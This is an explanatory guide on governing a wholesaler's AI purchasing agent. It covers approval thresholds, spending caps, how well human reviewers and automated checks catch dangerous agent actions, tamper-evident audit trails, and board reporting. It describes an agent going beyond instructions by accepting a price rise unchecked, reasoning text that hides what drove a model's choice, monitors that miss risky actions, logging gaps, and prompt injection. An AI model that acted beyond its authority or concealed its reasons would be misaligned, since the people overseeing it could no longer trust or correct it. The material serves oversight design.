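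By the same formula, and with the same reviewer, the board's $10,000 ceiling would be the right working threshold only if the agent got about one payment in 1,500 wrong. At the start, the wholesaler can't know whether the agent is that accurate. Even to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.5%, it would need about 600 payments without an error, which would take 30 weeks at 20 payments a week. The purchasing department could get this evidence sooner by running the agent on 600 old invoices in a test system, but those won't include new kinds of fraud. Until it has such figures, it should assume a high error rate and set a low threshold.

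### Rare disasters and small sums that add up

The formula uses average losses, which are a poor guide when a single loss could close the company. Checking an email takes two minutes and costs $1.60. If one email in a million disclosed something that cost the wholesaler $1 million and put it out of business, a review with a 60% catch rate would prevent an average loss of only 60 cents per email, so by the formula it wouldn't be worth doing. But the agent sends about 20,800 emails a year, so without review the company would have about a 2% chance of ruin each year. The wholesaler couldn't measure this risit either, since it would wait an average of 48 years for the first such email.

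If an error in an action would end the company, it is better to withhold the agent's permission to take that action than to require approval. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors still misses 40%, which is too great a risk here. The company can, for instance, give the agent no access to a document whose misuse would do that damage.

Small payments can add up to a large sum without anyone approving them. With a threshold of $1,330, the agent could schedule 20 payments of $1,300 in a week, or $26,000 in total. The expected loss is only $130 a week if errors are independent, but they may not be. After a model update, the agent might misread every invoice with a discount line, and a fraudster who has guessed the threshold can send several invoices for $1,290.

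A cumulative cap limits the total the agent can pay without a person's approval. With a cap of $10,000 a week, the first seven payments of $1,300 would go through and the other 13 would wait. Reviewing those 13 takes about an hour and costs $52, and on average it prevents losses of about $51. At this size, the cap therefore has almost no net cost to the wholesaler, and it cuts the most the agent could pay without approval in a week from $26,000 to $9,100.

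The cap has to take into account how long it takes to discover an error. If the finance department compares payments with suppliers' statements only once a month, a weekly cap of $10,000 could allow losses of $40,000 before anybody notices. A separate limit per supplier would stop a single fraudster sooner. The wholesaler should also have somebody check a few payments below the threshold at random, so that nobody can count on avoiding review by staying under it.

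Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's collection, caps the total its payroll agent can pay. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises the agent to use certain employee records and limits the whole bank transfer to the sum of the basic salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The director makes one decision a month instead of approving each salary. This suits payroll because the total barely changes, so the director knows in advance roughly what it should be. The wholesaler's purchases vary more, so it would need a wider margin, which would give less protection.

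Caps can also limit the number of actions instead of the dollar amount. For example, an agent might be allowed to change ten order quantities a day without approval. If it confuses pans with cases of pans, the eleventh change would go to a buyer, who might then notice the mistakes in the first ten.

### How much reviewing one department can do

A buyer who spent two minutes checking each of the week's 400 emails would need more than 13 hours. Checking the 20 payments, and the 80 record changes at two minutes each, would bring the total to almost 18 hours. The wholesaler bought the software to save its buyers' time, but these checks would take up nearly half of one employee's working week.

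The six tests reduce this workload considerably. If 300 of the emails use the set wording, and 30 record changes and ten payments need approval, the reviewers need a little over five hours a week. That is about an hour a day, which is manageable for a department with several buyers. But a department that agrees to review every action will probably keep up by spending ten seconds on each email instead of two minutes.

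### Do reviewers catch errors?

The 60% catch rate was invented, and the best recent evidence suggests it may be far too high. That evidence comes from Claude Code, an agent that writes software and, in its manual mode, asks the user before it runs a command. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an experiment with 1,053 professional testers whom the company had hired through a research vendor.

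The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

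Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a separate AI model that reviews each action, and it blocked 89% of them. The company had an interest in the result, because it sells this product and published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check. The testers also had no code of their own to protect, which may have made them careless. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than most real errors.

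In Anthropic's data, ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests, which is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. But an approval rate can't show whether anyone reads the requests. If the wholesaler's agent gets 0.5% of its emails wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them, and so would a buyer who rejected two a week at random without reading any.

Many users switch approval requests off. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude not to ask again about a type of command. As of June, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a request, and most of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything. Users seem to loosen these controls as they gain experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*,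 an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent approve everything itself about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time.

These users may still be supervising the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports from the same study that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. They watch the work and intervene instead of approving every action. This works for programmers because they can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but a buyer who sees the agent email the wrong price can't take the email back.

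Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on systems where mistakes do more damage.

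People also rely too much on machines outside software, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog essay, cites a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues. When an automated aid failed to raise an alarm, participants who had the aid missed 41% of the problems, while those without it missed 3%. The essay also describes a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Part of that change could be justified if the code had improved.

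### Would purchasing staff do better?

The 13.6% probably won't apply exactly to a purchasing department. Programmers see permission requests as interruptions to their own work, and the requests often contain commands that are hard to decipher. A buyer should catch more, because she reads ordinary sentences about suppliers she knows and the wholesaler can make reviewing part of her job.

A wrong email can look normal. "We confirm the new price from Monday" is an expensive mistake if the contract doesn't allow the increase, and the buyer can only find out by opening the contract. After forty harmless drafts in a row, she may not bother. If she reviewed all the agent's emails, she would pass fifty before the end of each day, and Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing after the fiftieth.

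The catch rate makes a large difference to the wholesaler's threshold.

| Share of faulty payments caught | Loss above which a $4 review pays |
|---|---|
| 60% (first assumption) | $1,330 |
| 30% | $2,670 |
| 13.6% (average in Anthropic's experiment) | $5,880 |
| 5% (after 50 or more requests) | $16,000 |

A careless reviewer probably spends less than five minutes on each payment, so the figures in the lower rows are somewhat exaggerated. More importantly, a low catch rate doesn't make it safe for the agent to pay alone. If reviewers catch 5% of errors, reviewing a $15,000 payment isn't worth $4, but the errors are as expensive as before. The company should improve the review or take away the agent's permission to make such payments.

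### Is approval just a rubber stamp?

Critics of human approval argue that a bad review is worse than none. Managers who believe that a person checks every payment may not pay for other controls. According to the blog essay, Ben Green examined 41 policies that required human oversight of algorithms in a 2022 study and concluded that such oversight mainly creates compliance on paper and shifts the blame. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) call this kind of oversight "ceremonial" and argue that unaided people can't keep up with the volume and variety of agents' actions.

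The criticism is persuasive when a buyer has to approve 400 emails a week, but much less so when the buyer reviews ten large payments, each shown with its invoice, order and delivery record. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Whether an approval step works therefore depends heavily on how the company designs it.

IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear. For example, the coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent explains complicated commands in plain language and mentions any side effects. A request about a price increase for pans could read: "The supplier asks for 8% more. Clause 4 fixes the price until December. Accepting would cost $16,000 on open orders." The software should take the clause and the amount from the company's records, because a summary written by the agent may repeat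 the agent's own mistake. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests asking reviewers to write down a reason before approving or rejecting, which is hard to do without reading the request.

It may also help to ask for approval of larger pieces of work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests. They may reject a plan because they want something different, so this doesn't prove that they find more errors in plans. Still, a buyer who sees Thursday's payments in one list can notice two invoices for the same ovens, which she would probably miss if the requests arrived two days apart.

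**Planted errors.** The wholesaler can measure its own catch rate by planting errors, as Anthropic did. The purchasing manager could add five faulty drafts a week to the buyers' queue and set the mail system to block any that somebody approves. After a quarter, she would have 65 results, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 12 percentage points. She couldn't get this estimate from real errors, because at an error rate of 0.5%, the 100 emails reviewed each week contain about one error every two weeks, and she would hear about the missed ones only if a supplier complained.

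She should tell the buyers that tests happen, but not when. If the catch rate is low, she should first reduce the number of requests, because punishing individuals would give them a reason to reject good drafts to be safe.

IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists both indicators among the additions made in May. Review time is easier to interpret, because a buyer who approves 50 emails in five minutes hasn't read them, while a low override rate may only mean that the agent is working well.

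If two approvers each catch 60% of errors and work independently, together they catch 84%. The second review also costs $4 but finds only errors that the first one missed, so by the formula it is worth the money only when the possible loss is above about $3,330. But the approvers may not work independently. A finance clerk who sees that a buyer has already approved a payment may assume that it is correct, in which case the second review adds nothing. The two should therefore do different checks. For instance, the buyer could compare the invoice with the delivery while the clerk phones the supplier about an unusual amount.

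Anthropic's figures suggest that having both a person and an automated check review commands may also help less than expected. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the automated check's.

**Automated checks.** Even so, the automated check did far better than the testers, and fatigue doesn't affect it. A company could let it handle routine actions and send only the doubtful ones to a person. But its results look worse on real actions than on ones written for a test. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check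 detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The same error could easily occur with an email agent, because "clear the backlog by Friday" sounds like permission to answer everything.

These results come from code, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable ones for email. In a 22 October 2026 update, it nevertheless announced that the mode with the automated check would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans, including Team. A company that relies on Claude asking before it sends an email should check its settings after a change like this.

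Under the delegation, each invoice must match an order and a delivery record. This rule is a more reliable check on payments than a second AI model, because the payment system can apply it the same way every time.

**Delayed sending.** The mail system could hold each message for an hour so that a buyer can stop it. This makes an irreversible action reversible for a while, and the wait does little harm if the supplier doesn't need an immediate answer. It only works if somebody checks the queue, so messages that the agent writes at night should wait until the department has been open for an hour. Scheduled payments already have such a delay if the agent schedules them at least a day ahead.

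Reviewers can't recall an email after it is sent, but they can check a sample to learn how well the agent works without supervision. Suppose a buyer spends 80 minutes each week checking 40 of the 300 unreviewed emails, and recognises every error she sees. If the agent's error rate is 0.5%, she has only an 18% chance of finding an error in a given week, though the chance rises to 93% over a quarter. If an update pushes the error rate up to 5%, she has an 87% chance of finding an error in the first week. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that an agent has become much worse, but it takes a long time to confirm that an agent is very good.

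The wholesaler gets an error rate from the samples and a catch rate from the planted drafts, so after a few months it can replace the invented numbers in the formula with its own. Telukunta and colleagues propose also tying an agent's autonomy to an error budget, an idea from engineers who keep large computer systems running. The company decides in advance how many errors it will tolerate, then gives the agent more autonomy while errors stay below that number and less when they exceed it. Their paper is a preprint, and none of its three studies, which cover past failures, available tools and companies' maturity, tests whether such a budget works.

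The wholesaler could allow two faulty payments a quarter and, after a third, have a person approve every payment. At an error rate of 0.5%, it would expect 1.3 faulty payments a quarter and would exceed the limit by chance in about one quarter in seven. These false alarms are acceptable because reviewing all 20 payments takes an hour and forty minutes a week.

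## Records from which an agent's action can be reconstructed

To measure its agent's error rate, the wholesaler needs an audit trail, which is a stored record from which somebody can reconstruct what the agent did, what caused the action and who authorised it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that without such evidence nobody can determine whether an agent followed the rules, or who is responsible if it didn't.

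Most companies already keep logs, but each log usually covers one system. When the wholesaler's agent accepted the 8% price rise on pans, the mail server recorded that a message had left the purchasing department's address, but not the buyer's instruction, the order the agent had looked up or the setting that allowed the message to be sent. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that the harm comes from a sequence of steps, so the record has to preserve the steps in order, including what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked and which person it consulted.

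### What the audit trail must hold

| Item | What somebody can establish from it |
|---|---|
| The agent's own identity and its accountable owner | Whether the agent or an employee acted, and who answers for it |
| Versions of the model, prompt and settings | Whether something changed before the error; how to repeat the run |
| The instruction and who gave it | Whether the action had anything to do with the task |
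| The data read | What the agent had to work with; where a planted instruction may have come from |
| Each tool call, with its inputs and result | What the agent attempted and what happened |
| The limit applied, and its version | Whether the action was within the agent's authority |
| The approver and what that person saw | Whether a person made an informed decision |
| The final effect | Which message arrived, which record changed or how much money moved |

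Every entry also needs a time, and all the systems should take it from the same clock.

The record of an approval should include a copy of the request, because the approver's name alone proves little. If a buyer approved a price increase and the request left out the clause that forbids it, the company should fix the request before blaming the buyer. The action's final effect should be recorded separately because tool calls can fail. If the connection drops just after the agent tells the mail system to send an email, the agent may try again, and the recipient gets two emails although the agent's log shows one success.

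Because rules change, Oswal and Cadeddu recommend that each entry identify the version of the rule that applied at the time. Otherwise, nobody can tell next year what "set wording" meant in May. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends recording waivers. If the finance chief lets a $14,000 payment skip approval on the last day of the year, the record should include his name and reason.

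The software around the model should write the log entries, because the model can output "I checked the contract" without having opened it. *SARC* (2026) warns against summaries such as "the agent decided X", which don't show whether a person delegated the decision or the software made it alone.

Existing logs often don't meet this standard. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study that replayed stored agent logs to check them against rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so the checker could flag risky types of action but couldn't test a rule that depends on the order of events, such as "no payment before approval". A complete record makes an investigation possible, but someone still has to carry it out. In a test the paper also cites, on logs of failures by groups of agents, the best of three methods found the step at fault in only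 14.2% of cases.

### Why the agent needs its own login

If the purchasing agent shared a buyer's login, nobody could tell their actions apart in the logs. A buyer who promised a friend's company a large order could blame the agent. If the agent emailed the pan manufacturer while the buyer was at lunch, the buyer would find it hard to prove that he hadn't written the email. The purchasing manager also couldn't calculate the agent's error rate, because its mistakes would be mixed with the buyer's.

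*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that carry separate identifiers for the person and the agent. A purchasing system can then record both the agent that changed a delivery date and the buyer it acted for.

Separate names still don't prove that the agent was allowed to act. According to *Artificial Id* (2026), the record should show which part of the delegation covered each action and what the action changed. This matters most for scheduled work, such as sorting the mailbox overnight. There is no request to record, so the entry has to refer to the standing delegation.

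The link to the delegation is also useful after a prompt injection. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) would attribute an action to the delegation the agent was working under, even if hidden text in an email steered it. That attribution would not establish whether anyone at the wholesaler intended the action, but an investigator could use it to list everything the agent opened during the task and see whether anything left the company.

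Few companies seem able to trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, which sells identity software, in which only 28% of organisations could do this. An organisation that can trace its payment agent but not a test project would fall outside the 28%, so the figure doesn't support the paper's inference that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack the basis for accountability.

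### The price rise, entry by entry

Suppose the agent accepted the price rise on Thursday 14 May, and the wholesaler had a complete audit trail.

| No. | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 | Instruction from a buyer, under his own login: "Clear the backlog of supplier emails by Friday." |
| 2 | 09:02 | Purchasing agent starts. Owner: purchasing manager. Model version: 9 March. Prompt version: 6 |
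| 3 | 09:41 | Email read: the manufacturer asks for 8% more on steel pans and an answer by Friday |
| 4 | 09:41 | Order looked up. Result: 5,000 pans at $40 |
| 5 | 09:42 | Limit applied: settings version 12, under which replies to registered suppliers need no approval. The IT specialist made this change on 20 April; the purchasing manager's request is attached |
| 6 | 09:42 | Call to the mail system: send "We confirm the new price from Monday." Approver: none |
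| 7 | 09:42 | Effect: the manufacturer's mail server accepts the message |

The finance chief can see that the buyer never mentioned prices and that nobody read the reply before it went out. The vendor's new model had been running for two months, so a sudden change that morning is an unlikely cause. No entry records the agent opening the contract, which explains how it missed the clause that fixes the price.

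The attached request shows how the misunderstanding arose. The purchasing manager had written, "Please stop asking us to approve delivery dates," but the product had only one switch for all replies, and the IT specialist turned it off.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes adding a signed receipt that ties each action to the exact versions of the delegation and policies behind it. An auditor could later use the receipt to repeat the check. The pan email would pass again, because the software applied the setting correctly. The company would learn that it had to change the setting rather than the software.

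If entry 5, the limit applied, is missing, the wholesaler can still prove what the agent sent and that the manufacturer received it, but not whether the product was supposed to wait for approval. The settings page doesn't help, because the IT specialist turned approval back on that afternoon. If approval was on at 09:42, the product ignored it and the wholesaler may have a claim against the vendor, but if it was off, the mistake was the wholesaler's. The purchasing manager and the IT specialist would also be arguing from memory about what she had asked for.

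Some of the missing evidence may exist elsewhere, perhaps in an IT ticket or a backup of the settings. In controlled experiments, Nian and colleagues partly recovered information about responsibility without the usual logs. But the vendor is more likely to dispute a reconstruction than a record made at the time.

### How to protect the records

The agent's account should be able to add entries to the audit trail but not change or delete them. The trail should also be stored separately, under an administrator who doesn't run the agent. Otherwise, an IT specialist who turned off the approval requirement could also delete the evidence.

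Write-once storage gives stronger protection because it prevents a record from being changed or deleted until a date set in advance. Companies used to buy special discs for this, but cloud providers now offer it as a setting. US securities brokers must either store their electronic records this way or keep a full history of every change. The drawback is that personal data stored by mistake can't be deleted before the set date either.

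A hash chain makes changes visible instead of preventing them. A hash function turns any text into a short code that serves as its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, the smallest change gives a different one, and nobody can in practice find a second text with the same fingerprint. Each entry in the chain includes the fingerprint of the entry before it:

*fingerprint of entry 6 = hash (contents of entry 6 + fingerprint of entry 5).*

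Suppose the fingerprint of entry 5 is a41c (real ones are much longer). Someone later edits entry 5 to say that replies needed approval, and its fingerprint becomes 7be0. Entry 6 still contains a41c, so the mismatch exposes the edit. To hide it, the forger has to rewrite entry 6 as well, which changes that entry's fingerprint, and then has to rewrite every later entry in the chain.

A computer can do all that rewriting in seconds, so someone outside the forger's control must hold a fingerprint to compare. The wholesaler could email the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to its outside accountant every night. The number matters because deleting the last ten entries leaves a shorter chain with no mismatch. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose product also signs each entry, concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could rewrite the history. Anyone who held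 an earlier export could detect this but not prevent it. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes anchoring records on a blockchain, but a wholesaler that can email its accountant has little need for one.

These measures need not slow the agent much. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Oswal and Cadeddu warn of longer delays on a busy system, because each new entry has to wait for the one before it. A company can avoid the wait by signing entries shortly after the agent acts, but someone could alter an entry before it is signed. With 20 payments a week, the wholesaler can accept the delay. Its board could also require the payment system to refuse any payment from the agent that it can't record.

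Somebody also has to test the protection. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that the program meant to verify their records once showed the status "ready" for fifty days without verifying anything. Each month, the wholesaler could change one entry in a copy of the audit trail and check whether the alarm goes off.

### Events that nobody logged

A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never recorded in it. Because there was no entry for the contract, the finance chief concluded that the agent hadn't opened it. The missing entry is good evidence only if the system records every file the agent opens.

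When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file, the customer's audit log normally records that Copilot opened it on the employee's behalf. For part of 2025, the log sometimes omitted the file. Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed this in July 2025, then found that an employee could cause the omission by asking for the answer in a particular form. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files through Copilot without the log naming them.

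Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, which rated it "important" and completed a fix in August. He writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that Microsoft declined to give the flaw a public vulnerability number because customers didn't have to install anything, and told him it had no plans to notify them. heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) reports that Microsoft had known about the flaw for months. According to Korman, another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed it a year earlier. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the log listed the files correctly in a test after the fix.

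Korman tells companies that used Copilot before the fix that their log is "probably wrong". He found the gap by accident, so others may well have triggered it too, but he doesn't estimate how often. Customers can't tell either, because the fix didn't restore the missing entries. Microsoft's reason for not issuing a number makes sense for a flaw that an automatic update removes completely, but much less sense here, because a company might still rely on the faulty log in a dispute.

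A similar gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports that for at least four weeks in August and September 2025, Microsoft didn't log certain changes to agents' settings. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users, turned off its conversation log and published the new version without leaving a record of those changes. Microsoft fixed the logging by October. Knowles's company, Datadog, which sells monitoring software, later found that two of the four types of event were again sometimes missing from the log. In March 2026, Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem. At the wholesaler, entry 5 depends on a record of this kind of change.

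A company can look for missing entries by comparing records that different systems make independently. If the wholesaler's audit trail contains 400 sent emails for the week and the mail server recorded 403 from the agent's account, somebody should find the other three. The accounting department can check payments against bank statements the same way. File reads are harder to check, because the file system may not keep its own count. Before relying on a new product, IT can have it open ten known files in different ways and look for all ten in the log.

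### Does the model's reasoning explain the action?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can store this text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log it, including the plans the agent rejected and the influence of information it retrieved. *Artificial Id*, however, considers a record without the model's reasoning sufficient if it identifies the agent, the delegation, the tool and the effect.

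A model's written reasoning can be plausible and still leave out the factor that decided what the model did. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, some of which contained a hint about the answer. In cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, and so had evidently used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, and answering a quiz isn't the same as managing a mailbox. The reasoning may also be more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it.

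Suppose the agent wrote before sending the pan email, "Steel prices have risen, so the increase is reasonable." The real cause might have been the manufacturer's Friday deadline. The purchasing department could test this by giving the agent the manufacturer's email 50 times with the deadline and 50 times without it, in a copy of the system that can't send anything. If the agent accepts the increase 30 times with the deadline and four times without it, the deadline clearly affects its decision. To run the test, the department needs the stored prompt, settings and data, and the vendor must still offer the model the agent used.

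The agent's reasoning is worth keeping for a while as a source of ideas to test. It shouldn't count as proof that the agent checked something, because the tool calls are more reliable evidence of that.

Corporate Board Member's *When The Audit Trail Is Only An Algorithm* (2026), by a former deputy chief auditor of IBM, argues that it is often impossible to retrace an AI's decision. This is true of the calculation inside the model, but a company can still retrace what the agent read, which rule applied and what changed. Those are the facts it needs to decide who should have prevented the pan email.

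### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The wholesaler's purchasing agent does neither, but an agent that filtered job applications in the human resources mailbox would probably be high-risk, even if it ran on the same software.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these records must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not meet the requirement because they omit how people delegated and supervised work.

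According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. They must also assign competent people to oversee the system. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove this oversight. It recommends keeping evidence of who the named reviewer is, what authority that person has, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

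A vendor that runs the agent on its own computers may control most of the logs. EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the duty of providers to keep the logs they control, but a company shouldn't rely on that duty in a dispute with its vendor. The contract should let the company export the logs, including when the subscription ends.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Some earlier guides, including Corporate Board Member's, give the old date of 2 August 2026. Systems already in use on the new dates are mostly exempt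 until their design changes significantly, so a company relying on this exemption should find out whether its vendor's updates amount to such a change.

Existing rules on financial reporting apply whether a person or an agent makes the accounting entry. The US Securities Exchange Act requires listed companies to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. They must also have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's general or specific authorisation. For the wholesaler's agent, the delegation would be the general authorisation, and a buyer's approval of a large payment would be the specific one. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the external auditor must give an opinion on them. UK law requires every company to keep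 records that explain its transactions, for three years if it is private and six if it is public.

KPMG, the accounting firm, points out that agents can check transactions as they happen instead of at the end of the month, but that a company's controls then have to change. If the wholesaler's written control requires a buyer to compare each invoice with the order, and the agent now does this, a buyer's signature no longer proves that the comparison was made, so the evidence has to come from the agent's audit trail.

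*Ensuring Financial Integrity in an Agentic AI Workflow* (Magee, 2026), an article for the US National Association of Corporate Directors, describes an audit committee that asks who authorised an agent's scope and whether a person reviewed its output. Magee says most management teams couldn't reconstruct the answer. He proposes an audit trail with seven components, ranging from a register of models to a review of directors' insurance. The insurance review is useful, but it can't show what an agent did, so a company should keep it separate from the record of actions.

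### Privacy, storage and lawsuits

The wholesaler's trail would contain suppliers' emails and a record of how quickly each buyer approves requests. The purchasing manager needs the approval times to tell whether anyone reads the requests. If she also uses them in pay reviews, buyers may leave each request open for a minute to look careful, which would make the times useless. Department totals could give her what she needs, with individual records opened only to investigate a particular error. Employees should know in advance what the trail records. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

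The company can also store less. When Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses an undefined action, it records the names of the fields involved but not their contents, because nobody has yet decided which contents are safe to keep. Emails can stay in the mail archive, and the chain can hold only their fingerprints. If data protection law later requires the company to delete an email, the chain remains intact, but nobody can read what the agent read.

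If each of the 2,000 weekly actions takes up 50 kilobytes, the trail grows by about 5 gigabytes a year, which costs a few dollars to keep in the cloud. Reading it is far more expensive, because a lawyer who spent one minute on each of a year's 104,000 actions would need more than 1,700 hours.

If the company is sued, its opponent can demand relevant records, and the company may have to pay for someone to read them. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that Copilot's detailed records could widen such demands. If the log shows that Copilot briefly opened a file while answering a question, the other side may ask for that file too. An agent that can open only one supplier's records exposes fewer files to such requests. Lawsuits can also affect the records that the AI vendor keeps. In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a US court ordered OpenAI in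 2025 to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed.

Records can hurt the company that kept them. In a dispute about the pans, the manufacturer's lawyers could look for earlier price rises that the agent had accepted. They could also use a line of reasoning such as "the contract may forbid this, but the backlog has to be cleared", even if it had nothing to do with why the agent acted. Keeping nothing, which some managers may think is safer, would leave the wholesaler with no evidence against its vendor, and the manufacturer would still have the email.

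It is better for a company to delete each kind of record on a fixed schedule, once that kind is no longer useful. The AI Act's six months would be too short for the wholesaler, because in most US states a party has four years to sue over a sale of goods.

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, limits, approvals and effects | Seven years | Outlasts most disputes over sales and accounts |
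| Emails and files the agent read | As long as the order they concern | Explains the action without a second archive |
| The model's written reasoning | 90 days | Helps mainly with recent errors |
| Individual approval times | One year | Shows whether reviews are getting worse |

The wholesaler must stop the deletions as soon as it expects a lawsuit. US federal courts can act against a party that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records, and the consequences are worse if the party intended to keep those records from the other side. When the purchasing manager objects to the pan price in writing, she should tell IT the same day to keep every record connected with that order, including the agent's reasoning, which would otherwise be deleted in August.

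## What the board is told and who checks it

The wholesaler's agent takes 26,000 actions in an ordinary quarter, and the directors will read perhaps one page about them. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) describes this as a constraint on all boards, since directors meet only periodically and rely heavily on information that others present. Even if the audit trail is complete, someone has to choose which parts of it to include on that page.

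### How a warning disappears on the way up

Suppose a fraudster writes to the agent twice in August, posing as an oven manufacturer with a new bank account. Both times, the agent tries to change the account number and the purchasing system blocks the change.

| Where the information arrives | When | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | At once | Two refused changes to a manufacturer's bank details, with the emails that prompted them |
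| Purchasing manager, the agent's owner | Weekly | "Two bank changes blocked, both from the same false address" |
| Finance chief | Monthly | "14 actions blocked, no losses" |
| Audit committee | Quarterly | "41 actions blocked, controls working" |
| Full board | Quarterly | "No incidents" |

Every line is true, but the directors never learn that someone is trying to steal from the company. If they knew, they might ask whether the fraudster had also written to the accounts clerks, who can change bank details. Each person shortened the message for a busier reader. The purchasing manager also depends on the agent, and the finance chief approved its budget, so neither has much reason to make the agent sound dangerous.

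The board can reduce this loss by specifying the figures it wants and having software count them directly from the logs. Managers can add comments, but they need the committee's agreement to drop or redefine a figure. The board can also require that some events be reported to the committee individually, even if they turn out to be harmless. These should include attempts at prohibited actions, such as changing bank details. Urgent events shouldn't wait for a quarterly report.

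PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), a paper for directors, suggests that technology and business leaders present to the board together. At the wholesaler, this would mean inviting the purchasing manager as well as the finance chief, because she has read the fraudster's emails, which he probably hasn't.

### Which committee should deal with agents?

The law requires boards to make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system, but it leaves the choice of committee to them. AICD and the Human Technology Institute say not every organisation needs a dedicated AI body, as long as the board can see how the company manages and monitors its AI. PwC expects the full board to oversee strategy and committees to divide the rest. Only 17% of boards in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, have a technology committee, up from 15% in 2021.

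| Home | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | Every director hears the same report | Agents compete with everything else on the agenda |
| Audit committee | Already oversees payments, financial controls and the auditors | May overlook harm that leaves no trace in the accounts, such as a leaked price list |
| Risk committee | Looks at fraud, privacy and security together | Many companies outside finance don't have one |
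| Technology committee | Its members are more likely to understand the software | May treat a question about authority as an IT question |

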